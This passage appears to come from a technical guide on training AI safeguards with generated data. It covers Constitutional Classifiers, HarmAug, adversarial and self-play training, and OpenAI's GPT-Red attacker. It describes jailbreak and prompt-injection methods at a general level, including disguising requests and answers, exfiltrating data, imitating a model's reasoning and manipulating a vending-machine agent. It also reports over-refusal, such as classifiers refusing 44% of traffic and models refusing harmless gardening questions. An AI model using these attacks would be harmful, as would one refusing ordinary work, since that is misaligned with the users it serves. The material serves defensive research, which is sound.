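A harmless near-neighbour is an acceptable text that resembles a restricted one. For the chemical weapons classifiers, the published rules list three kinds of harmless content: ordinary chemistry, everyday subjects such as gardening advice, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as asking how to make a fake ID. The last kind counts as harmless because these classifiers are meant to detect only chemical weapons content, and the model's own safety training has to handle other harmful requests.

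Some entries on the harmless list seem to mirror the wording of the restricted list. For example, the restricted list mentions scaling up production, and the harmless list includes scaling up agriculture. Without such examples, a classifier could learn to flag "scaling up" regardless of what the user wants to produce.

Training on harmless examples reduces false alarms and also helps a classifier catch more harm. Suppose the gardening forum will tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless posts. If its classifier gives many posts like "My own tomatoes are a disgrace" a score of 0.9, the forum has to set the threshold above 0.9, and real insults that score 0.8 get through. If training on similar harmless posts lowers their scores to 0.2, the forum can lower the threshold and catch those insults.

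Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless rules, and found that including these examples improved robustness by more than 40%. Both training sets contained the contractors' harmless text, so general harmless text could not replace examples written to mark the boundary. Leaving out any one of the three kinds also made the classifiers worse. Early experiments suggested that a team can keep improving the list by adding harmless subjects that the previous classifier blocked too often.

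### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier has to decide whether to stop an answer before it has seen the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training loss for an answer with tokens t₁ to t_T is

L = λ × L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k)), summed over k from 1 to T

- L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It keeps the classifier practised at modelling language, which helps to prevent overfitting.
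- λ sets how much next-token prediction counts.
- y is the label of the whole answer, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
- p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k) is the classifier's estimate after the first k tokens.
- L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. It is small when the estimate agrees with the label and large when the classifier is confidently wrong.

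Training starts with the separate estimate at each token, which makes early training more stable, then gradually replaces it with the highest estimate so far. Using the highest estimate matches how the system works, because once it has stopped an answer, a lower score on a later token can't undo the decision. Suppose a harmless four-token answer gets estimates of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The false alarm on the second token adds 2.3 to the loss once with separate estimates, but it counts again at the third and fourth tokens with the highest estimate so far, which raises the total loss from 2.6 to 7.0.

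The system sometimes stops an answer too late. In a test with 10,000 attacks, the user would have seen harmful information before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

### The human red-teaming programme

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were looking for a universal bypass, a single strategy that works on nearly all the questions in a subject. Someone trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so a trick that works on one question is much less dangerous. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation in which an attacker has a 95% chance of completing each step with an unguarded model and, on their assumptions, 77% with a guarded one. The chance of completing all ten steps of a ten-step process would then fall from 60% to 7%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker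 can't recover from a mistake.

Participants had to get answers to ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 of them were active. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate.

A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. None of the 113 reports got at least half the helpful-only model's score on all ten questions. No report reached the full level of detail on more than five questions. Many of the best reports exploited the grading by making the question more innocent, or by producing very long answers that happened to cover checklist items.

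However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's consumer website. That was too much for a commercial product, and refusing so much also made the system harder to get past. The team later trained better classifiers on the same CBRN rules, which refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better on a sample of the participants' attacks. But those participants had not been trying to beat the new classifiers, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would hold up against people trying to beat them.

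### The automated test

For a separate test, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, to detect only chemical weapons content. They generated attacks by combining known techniques and kept those that worked on a helpful-only model. The held-out set had 5,681 attacks that used techniques or rewriting methods that were not in the classifiers' training data.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the held-out attacks on its own, and over 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. They also raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant.

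The average error rate over ordinary conversations understates how often the classifiers wrongly flag chemists' questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem may be that small models do not understand advanced chemistry well enough.

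The 95% also applies to a fixed set of attacks, whereas people can keep adjusting theirs. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal bypass. Participants got faster feedback than a real attacker would, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week it ran. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty had found one universal bypass. This seems to refer to the demonstration, since the programme with 405 invited participants found none.

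### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the original system. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking material. They could also get an answer past the output classifier, which did not see the request, by having the model disguise the answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. These attacks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

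The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. It needed no new kind of training data, because the existing input classifier worked well when given both. But it used 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers, so the team looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less compute.

The final system uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe was trained on the same generated data as the other classifiers, and about a quarter of that data was enough.

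Training the probe required a different loss. If two generated answers began with the same harmless sentence and only one became harmful, the original loss would push the score for that sentence towards 0.5. This would cause false alarms in real traffic, where hardly any such openings lead to harm. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score z over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), with τ set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so scoring the opening as harmless adds little to the loss, even in the harmful answer.

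The table compares the four tested designs. A high-risk bypass is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Extra computation, relative to the original | High-risk bypasses | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
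| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computation. Anthropic estimates that it uses, in total, about 1% of the computation needed to run the model.

The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker, because red teamers found so few bypasses. If it were as vulnerable per query as the original, there would be about a 15% chance of a result at least this favourable. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed during the project. Nobody in the programme found a universal bypass of the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the programme found universal bypasses of the design with two external classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

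Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from the earlier paper. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final system's rate is just under a third lower than that.

### Bypasses found in 2026

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported universal bypasses of both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The bypasses worked on biological misuse questions that the institute had not used to develop them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two later incidents. In April, the institute found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 in less than six hours. In June, researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly bypassed Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The US government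 then restricted access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it.

Anthropic called the Fable 5 bypass narrow and disputed its severity. The bypass also concerned cyberattacks, so it isn't direct evidence about classifiers built for CBRN weapons. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. A company can apparently fix a known bypass within weeks, but the 99% figure covers only the technique already reported.

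Stricter classifiers also block more legitimate work. Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be misused.

The defence now makes bypasses difficult for most people, but it does not reliably stop experts with automated tools. Anthropic does not treat the problem as solved. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety measures catch up. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that it also delayed its latest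 frontier model by six weeks, partly to strengthen safeguards against hacking.

### HarmAug and distillation

Few organisations have a helpful-only model or can pay hundreds of people to attack their system. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) uses open models instead, and aims for a classifier small enough to run on a phone. It uses distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the judgements of a larger "teacher". The teacher is Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and the student is a version of DeBERTa with 435 million.

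The existing training data, a public dataset called WildGuardMix, had too little variety in its harmful requests, so the team had Gemma-1.1-2b, a small safety-trained model, write 100,000 more. Gemma complied only 13% of the time when asked plainly. The researchers raised this to 97% by exploiting a known weakness in how developers train models to refuse. Both rates are based on phrase matching and don't measure how much of the output was usable.

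Each request then went into the data three times: with a refusal from Llama 3, with a harmful answer from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to comply, and with no answer at all. Llama Guard 3 labelled every version. The student's training minimises the average over the examples of

(1 − λ) × D_KL(teacher ‖ student) + λ × L_BCE

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the second measures how far they are from the dataset label. The team set λ to 0.5, so the two terms have equal weight.

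They also found that the student learned best from the teacher's yes-or-no verdicts, without its confidence. With such verdicts, the two loss terms are identical for generated examples, because the teacher also supplied the labels. The terms can differ for WildGuardMix examples. If the teacher classifies an example as harmful but its dataset label is harmless, the student minimizes its loss by outputting 0.5.

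### What the generated requests added

The next table gives averages over four public tests. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. Like AUROC, it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but its value depends on how common harmful examples are in the test data.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8 billion | 0.708 | 0.772 |
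| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.748 | not available |
| DeBERTa, no generated data | 435 million | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| DeBERTa, with words swapped, added or deleted | 435 million | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| DeBERTa, with requests from a GFlowNet | 435 million | 0.728 | 0.805 |
| DeBERTa, with HarmAug | 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The student outperformed its teacher even without the generated data, presumably because it also learned from WildGuardMix's labels. HarmAug therefore accounts for only part of the student's lead, adding 0.8 points of F1 and 4.0 points of AUPRC.

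That gain came from the two tests in which the classifier sees only a request. Average AUPRC rose by about 8 points on those tests but fell by 0.2 points on the two that pair a request with an answer. The new requests seem to have helped the student classify requests more than the generated answers helped it classify answers. As it stands, the method would probably be of little use to a team that mainly wants to screen a model's output.

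Lee and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to see what mattered:

- **Generator.** AUPRC was 0.836 with Gemma's requests and between 0.812 and 0.822 with those of five other models, most of them larger. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 gave almost the same F1, and the tuned version had a slightly higher AUPRC (0.819 against 0.812). Instruction tuning therefore made little difference to how useful the requests were.
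- **Amount of data.** Results improved as the number of generated examples rose from 20,000 to 100,000, but by less each time. The team suspects that the requests were becoming repetitive.
- **Student size.** AUPRC rose from 0.759 with 71 million parameters to 0.836 with 435 million. The type of model also mattered, since a version of Qwen2 with 494 million parameters reached only 0.706.

On a rented GPU, the student cost about a quarter as much to run as Llama Guard 3. It still used up to 3.4 GB of memory, and the team did not test it on a phone. The phones they mention have 6 to 12 GB, and an app can normally use only a small part of that. The 71-million-parameter version needs about 0.9 GB, but it scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on both measures.

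The small classifier also worked as a judge for automated red teaming. When it replaced Llama Guard 3 in training a GFlowNet to write attacks, training time fell from over 17 hours to about nine. Llama Guard 3 then gave the finished attacks an average score of 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.99 when it was the judge during training. Two older small classifiers did not work as judges, because the generator learned to get scores of 0.84 from them with attacks that Llama Guard 3 scored at zero.

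### Who could repeat the work

| | Constitutional Classifiers | HarmAug |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A helpful-only model inside Anthropic | Gemma-1.1-2b, an open safety-trained model |
| Source of labels | The written rule behind each example | Llama Guard 3's verdict |
| Generated data | Amount undisclosed | 100,000 requests, each used three times |
| Classifier | Fine-tuned Claude models, later with a probe | DeBERTa, with 435 million parameters |
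| Tested against | Thousands of hours of human attacks, plus automated ones | Public test sets and known attacks |
| Who could repeat it | A laboratory with a helpful-only model | A team with open models and a rented GPU |

Anthropic published its chemical weapons rules but withheld some details of its method for security reasons. Lee and colleagues released their code, data and student classifier, so others can check the results or train the classifier further. Lee and colleagues trained it further themselves when both it and Llama Guard 3 failed to recognise requests written in a code. After brief training on only 25 such examples, the student detected most of these requests, and it learned to detect them better than Llama Guard 3 did.

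The source of the labels limits what each method can detect. Anthropic can cover a new kind of harm by writing a rule, but the label will be wrong if the generator does not follow the rule. HarmAug checks every example with Llama Guard 3, so the student is likely to miss the same harms that model misses. HarmAug would not suit the gardening forum, whose standard for insults is much stricter than Llama Guard's.

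The forum could borrow the written rules and use an open model to generate the posts, with people checking a sample of the labels. It could also add harmless posts that closely resemble harmful ones, which made a large difference to Anthropic's classifiers. HarmAug generates only requests that are meant to be harmful and takes its harmless ones from WildGuardMix.

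## Training a model on attacks written by another model

A safeguard classifier does not change the model it protects, so an attack that gets past the classifier can fool the model as easily as before. For this reason, developers also train the model on generated attacks. The gardening forum could train its writing assistant on attack prompts paired with the replies the assistant should have given. But the assistant might learn to resist only those attacks, or only attacks from the same generator.

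### Safe answers to a fixed set of requests

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried the simplest version of this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot, and had GPT-3.5 turn each into an instruction and write a safe reply, usually a refusal. They then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these pairs with 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and trained small base models on the mixture.

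A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, trained without safety data, gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to the training data made its answers much less harmful and did not clearly lower its scores on general tests.

With all 2,000, the model also gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. In the paper's example, such a model may refuse to say how to kill weeds, which would make it useless to a gardening forum. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's classifiers also needed prompts of this kind.

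Phrasing also affected how well the training worked. Models trained on the original questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten ones. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, and expected skilled attackers to get unsafe responses despite the training.

### Attacker and target in alternating rounds

A fixed set of attacks loses its value once the target has learned to resist it. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, therefore trained an attacker and a target in turn. Both started as the same LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, tuned on ordinary instructions. Each round had three steps:

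1. The attacker read prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The target answered them, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness.
3. The researchers trained the attacker on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target on its own answers that had scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe.

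| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The rate of unsafe answers, as scored by the reward model, fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, which is the paper's headline reduction of 84.7%. Human raters found a smaller reduction, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or about 54%. The reward model had also selected the training answers, so the target may have learned to write answers that it scores highly. But the reward model also flagged fewer unsafe answers than people did from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Ge and colleagues had not trained with it, so it may miss the subtler failures of safer models. In either case, the human figure is the more reliable measure of the improvement.

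Ge and colleagues also had trouble collecting enough new training data once only about 10% of the attacker's prompts worked. They suggest bringing in human red teamers or other attack methods at that point.

Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, made more use of failures. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and tuned one copy to follow instructions and another to write attacks. In each round, the attacker wrote five attacks for each of 5,000 seed prompts, and the target answered each attack five times, which gave 125,000 answers. The researchers then trained both models with DPO. For an attack p with a safe answer s and an unsafe answer u, the target's loss is

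L = −log σ(β log [π(s|p) / π_old(s|p)] − β log [π(u|p) / π_old(u|p)])

where π is the model in training, π_old is the version from the previous round, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss starts at 0.69, when the two versions are identical. With β at 1, it falls to 0.22 if the new version makes the safe answer twice as likely and the unsafe one half as likely. The attacker's loss has the same form, with a successful attack in place of the safe answer and a failed one in place of the unsafe answer.

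Over three rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers on a fixed test set fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. Training the original target once on the data from all three rounds reduced the rate only to 26.8%, so updating the model between rounds helped. The target did not refuse noticeably more of XSTest's harmless prompts, and it refused fewer of the 300 harmless prompts that people had written in the style of attacks.

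Diao and colleagues also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The table gives the share of answers that a safety classifier labeled unsafe.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
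| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final target had trained on attacks from the round 2 attacker, and gave unsafe answers to 24.9% of that attacker's new attempts. It gave unsafe answers to 74.0% of attempts by the round 3 attacker, which it had not trained against. Each earlier version of the target shows the same gap. The target became much better at resisting the attackers it had trained against, but the attacker succeeded much more often after one more round of its own training.

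The 74.0% may be inflated, because the attacker had trained on the same classifier's verdicts and could have learned to exploit its mistakes. However, Meta's finished version of the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 17.7% of the final attacker's prompts. Those prompts were not designed for Meta's model, which also refused more of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, but the difference suggests that three rounds of training against one attacker make a model much less safe than a developer's full safety training does.

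### Attack and defence as a zero-sum game

In self-play, both sides learn at the same time. A judge gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. Harmful answers score below 0, a bare refusal scores 0, and safe, helpful answers score above 0. The attacker π_A chooses the prompts and the defender π_D chooses the answers. The objective is

max over π_D, min over π_A of E[r(x, y)]

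The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that a defender at equilibrium scores at least 0 on every prompt. The defender could always refuse and score 0, so its equilibrium score cannot be below 0. If it scored below 0 on any prompt, the attacker would do better by sending only that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

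This guarantee has limits even in theory. It covers only what the judge classifies as harmful. For a model that samples its answers at random, it applies to the average score on each prompt, so the model could still occasionally give a harmful answer if most of its answers were good. An assistant that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also meet the guarantee.

In practice, nobody can confirm that training has reached an equilibrium, because that would require knowing that no prompt would work better than the ones the attacker uses. The two models can also repeat earlier attacks and defenses. Suppose the forum's attacker stops asking for insults in the form of fiction because the assistant has learned to decline. The assistant then trains only on other tricks, gradually forgets how to decline this one, and becomes vulnerable to it again.

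Researchers have proposed several remedies. *CoER* (2026) trains against earlier opponents as well as the current one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker alone first, because a defender that wins nearly every time gives the attacker little to learn from. *CoDeL* (2026), which deals with prompt injection, also trains the defender on material without attacks, which should make the defender less likely to treat every document as hostile.

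### What self-play gained

Liu and colleagues built a system called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. Each side reasons privately before it writes, and the WildGuard classifier judges the result.

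The defender gets a reward if its answer is harmless and an equal penalty if the answer is harmful. It gets a second reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and an equal penalty for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of both, plus a reward for keeping the original request's intent. The defender has no matching term for this last reward, so the actual game is not exactly the zero-sum game in the proof.

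The comparison models trained only as defenders, on a fixed set of attacks. Some versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general ability. The first two columns of the table use disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality.

| Model | Harmful requests that worked | Harmless lookalikes answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
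|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, refusals removed | 99.1% | 99.2% | 19.2% |
| Meta's official version | 67.5% | 98.4% | 25.1% |
| Defender only | 69.5% | 94.4% | 10.0% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% | 10.5% |
| Defender only, with conversations | 43.2% | 89.4% | 14.6% |
| Self-play, with conversations | 24.0% | 80.6% | 16.3% |
| Self-play, no private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% | 13.7% |

The paper's main result is a 65.5% reduction in attack success rate, from 69.5% for defender-only training without conversations to 24.0% for self-play with conversations. When both methods include conversations, self-play reduces the rate from 43.2% to 24.0%, or by about 44%. When neither includes them, self-play reduces it by about 23%.

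Self-play also made over-refusal worse. Among models trained with conversations, the self-play model failed to answer 19.4% of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 10.6% for the defender-only model. The version without private reasoning resisted nearly every attack but answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. Some of the safety gain therefore probably comes from greater caution towards anything that looks like an attack.

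Preliminary experiments done later gave better results. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, self-play cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 24.7%, while compliance with harmless requests fell by only about 3% to 4%. Liu and colleagues also report better resistance to attacks spread over several messages, although they trained the model only on single messages.

### Explaining attacks to reasoning models

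Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so training data can include an explanation of the attack as well as a safe reply. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses such data in AdvSafe, a method that needs no self-play.

Shen and colleagues started with 1,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-V3.2 disguise each one until it fooled another copy of the model. Nearly all succeeded within 20 attempts, and the researchers kept trying the rest until they succeeded too. DeepSeek then read each successful attack and explained what the attacker wanted, how the disguise worked and how to recognise it, before writing a refusal. The researchers trained smaller reasoning models on the attacks, explanations and refusals.

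AdvSafe reduced the average attack success rate over four test sets from 66.7% to 6.7% for a student model with 7 billion parameters. Training on plain refusals reduced it only to 27.4%. AdvSafe also slightly raised the average score on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, from 64.7% to 65.2%. Those tests contain few questions that look harmful, so they are a poor measure of over-refusal.

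The closest comparison is with STAR-1, the collection that supplied the starting requests. It also includes reasoning, but nobody had refined its requests to fool a particular model, and training on it left attack success at 46.9%. AdvSafe changes both the attacks and the explanations, so this comparison cannot show which matters more. An experiment that paired AdvSafe's attacks with plain refusals would help separate their effects. The method is attractive for a small team because it needs only 1,000 examples and ordinary fine-tuning.

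### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Self-RedTeam used a small model and single messages. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play at OpenAI on a far larger scale. The model, also called GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI keeps it internal. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and the team calls this the largest documented training run for safety.

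Most of the training concerned prompt injection. The researchers took ordinary tasks from OpenAI's training data and let the attacker change one part of what the defender read. For example, the gardening forum's assistant might search the web for advice on slugs, and the attacker could replace one search result but not the user's request or the search tool. The tasks covered web browsing, email and calendars, software development and calls to other programs. Some attacks were images, such as a receipt with an instruction printed on it.

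In direct injection, the attacker sends the model a message that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, such as one never to reveal a PIN. To a lesser extent, the team also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, which are meant to get harmful help from a model.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
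2. GPT-Red writes an attack and tests it on the defender. It sees what the defender did and usually some feedback from a judge, then revises the attack. Once satisfied, it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
4. The system inserts the final attack into the task, and the defender carries on from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
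6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender gains nothing by abandoning the task, which discourages it from resisting attacks by refusing to work. But both sides can then lose if the attack fails and the defender does the task badly, so the proof about zero-sum games does not apply directly.

Jailbreak training uses a different reward. A judge scores how close the defender's answer is to the most harmful answer possible, and the attacker is trained to raise this score while the defender is trained to lower it. On its own, this would reward a defender for refusing everything. The researchers also reject attacks that contain the harmful material and only request a translation, since a successful one would give the user nothing new.

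In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. The team therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, and GPT-Red learned to probe each one. Later in training, it learned to write text that resembled the defender's private reasoning, and the defender sometimes treated this text as its own.

OpenAI next used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. The researchers ranked some of these attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's web post *GPT‑Red* (2026).

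### Scenarios, attempts and budgets

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The scenarios came from a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition.

The competition's own success rates are much lower than 13%, ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, because Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and made about four attempts per submission. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded.

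A rate per scenario, like the *DecodingTrust* rates based on 25 tries per prompt, depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An attacker with a 13% chance of success on each independent try would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in about 13 tries. Real tries are not independent, but the example shows that more tries can produce a large gap in rates per scenario.

The published comparison does not establish that GPT-Red and the human attackers had equal budgets. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had GPT-Red write a new one. GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 first, and they do not report matching the number of tests to the human effort. GPT-Red can also automate its testing. In one published example from a different task, it wrote a program that ran five versions of an attack five times each. The human competitors also had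 to hide the attack from the user, and it is unclear whether GPT-Red had to.

GPT-Red's lead comes partly from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. But GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries, so GPT-Red's training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

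GPT-Red also worked against a live system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel a customer's order.

### GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red and other attackers

The results for GPT-5.6 also use different measures. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one attempt in 2,000. If every attempt had that chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also reports that the model fails one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct injection benchmark as its best model did four months earlier. A fall from 60% to 10% would give the same ratio as a fall from 0.6% to 0.1%.

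| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The settings | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | The scenarios | Under 4% of attempts |
| Human attacks from the competition | The attackers and scenarios | None, after correcting one grading error |
| Withheld attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Stronger attacks, or new kinds of task | 11% to just under 50% |

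The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so it is not directly comparable with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1. At 4% per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about a third of the time. These tests also left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, which should make real attacks harder.

The last row is OpenAI's most demanding test of whether the training carries over. The researchers withheld GPT-Red's strongest attacks, one dataset from each type of task, and all the agentic coding tasks from training. Resistance improved on all of these during training, but ended between just over 50% and 89%. Wallace and colleagues note that mistakes in the labels and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible. Even so, these results are far from 0.05%.

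The training taught GPT-5.6 to resist more than the attacks it had already seen. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, and it also did better on Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game. But these attacks, like the ones from the competition, were fixed before anyone could adapt them to GPT-5.6. Dziemian and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences against which earlier attacks had a reported success rate of zero.

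OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red could adjust its attacks during a test but had not been trained to exploit GPT-5.6's weaknesses. Its low success rates are therefore more comparable to the 24.9% in the SEAS table than to the 74.0%. The closest equivalent to the 74.0% would come from testing a successor to GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues do not report such a test. GPT-5.6 might do much better than the small SEAS model against such an attacker, since it trained on far more varied attacks, but its resistance to GPT-Red does not show whether it would.

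In response to concerns about over-refusal, OpenAI says it tested general abilities and designed tasks to detect improper refusals. It says normal capabilities were unaffected but publishes no over-refusal rates. For agents, the relevant mistake would often be ignoring a legitimate instruction, such as a member's request that the forum's assistant follow the steps on a seed supplier's web page. Rewarding the defender for completing its task should discourage this, but readers can't tell how well it worked without a published rate.

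Outside testing also shows that this kind of resistance can be narrow. OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute still quickly found a universal jailbreak for the model. OpenAI's results concern prompt injection, so the jailbreak doesn't contradict them. An equally informative test of GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection would give outside attackers a stated number of attempts, let them adapt to the model, and report success per attempt and per scenario.

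## Risks of building generators and storing their output

A safety team that generates data to train a classifier or harden a model ends up with a generator that can write attacks or abuse on demand, and a large store of its output. Outsiders could misuse either one. The stored text can also cause problems within the team, because it changes the behaviour of models trained on it and people have to read some of it.

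### Withholding GPT-Red

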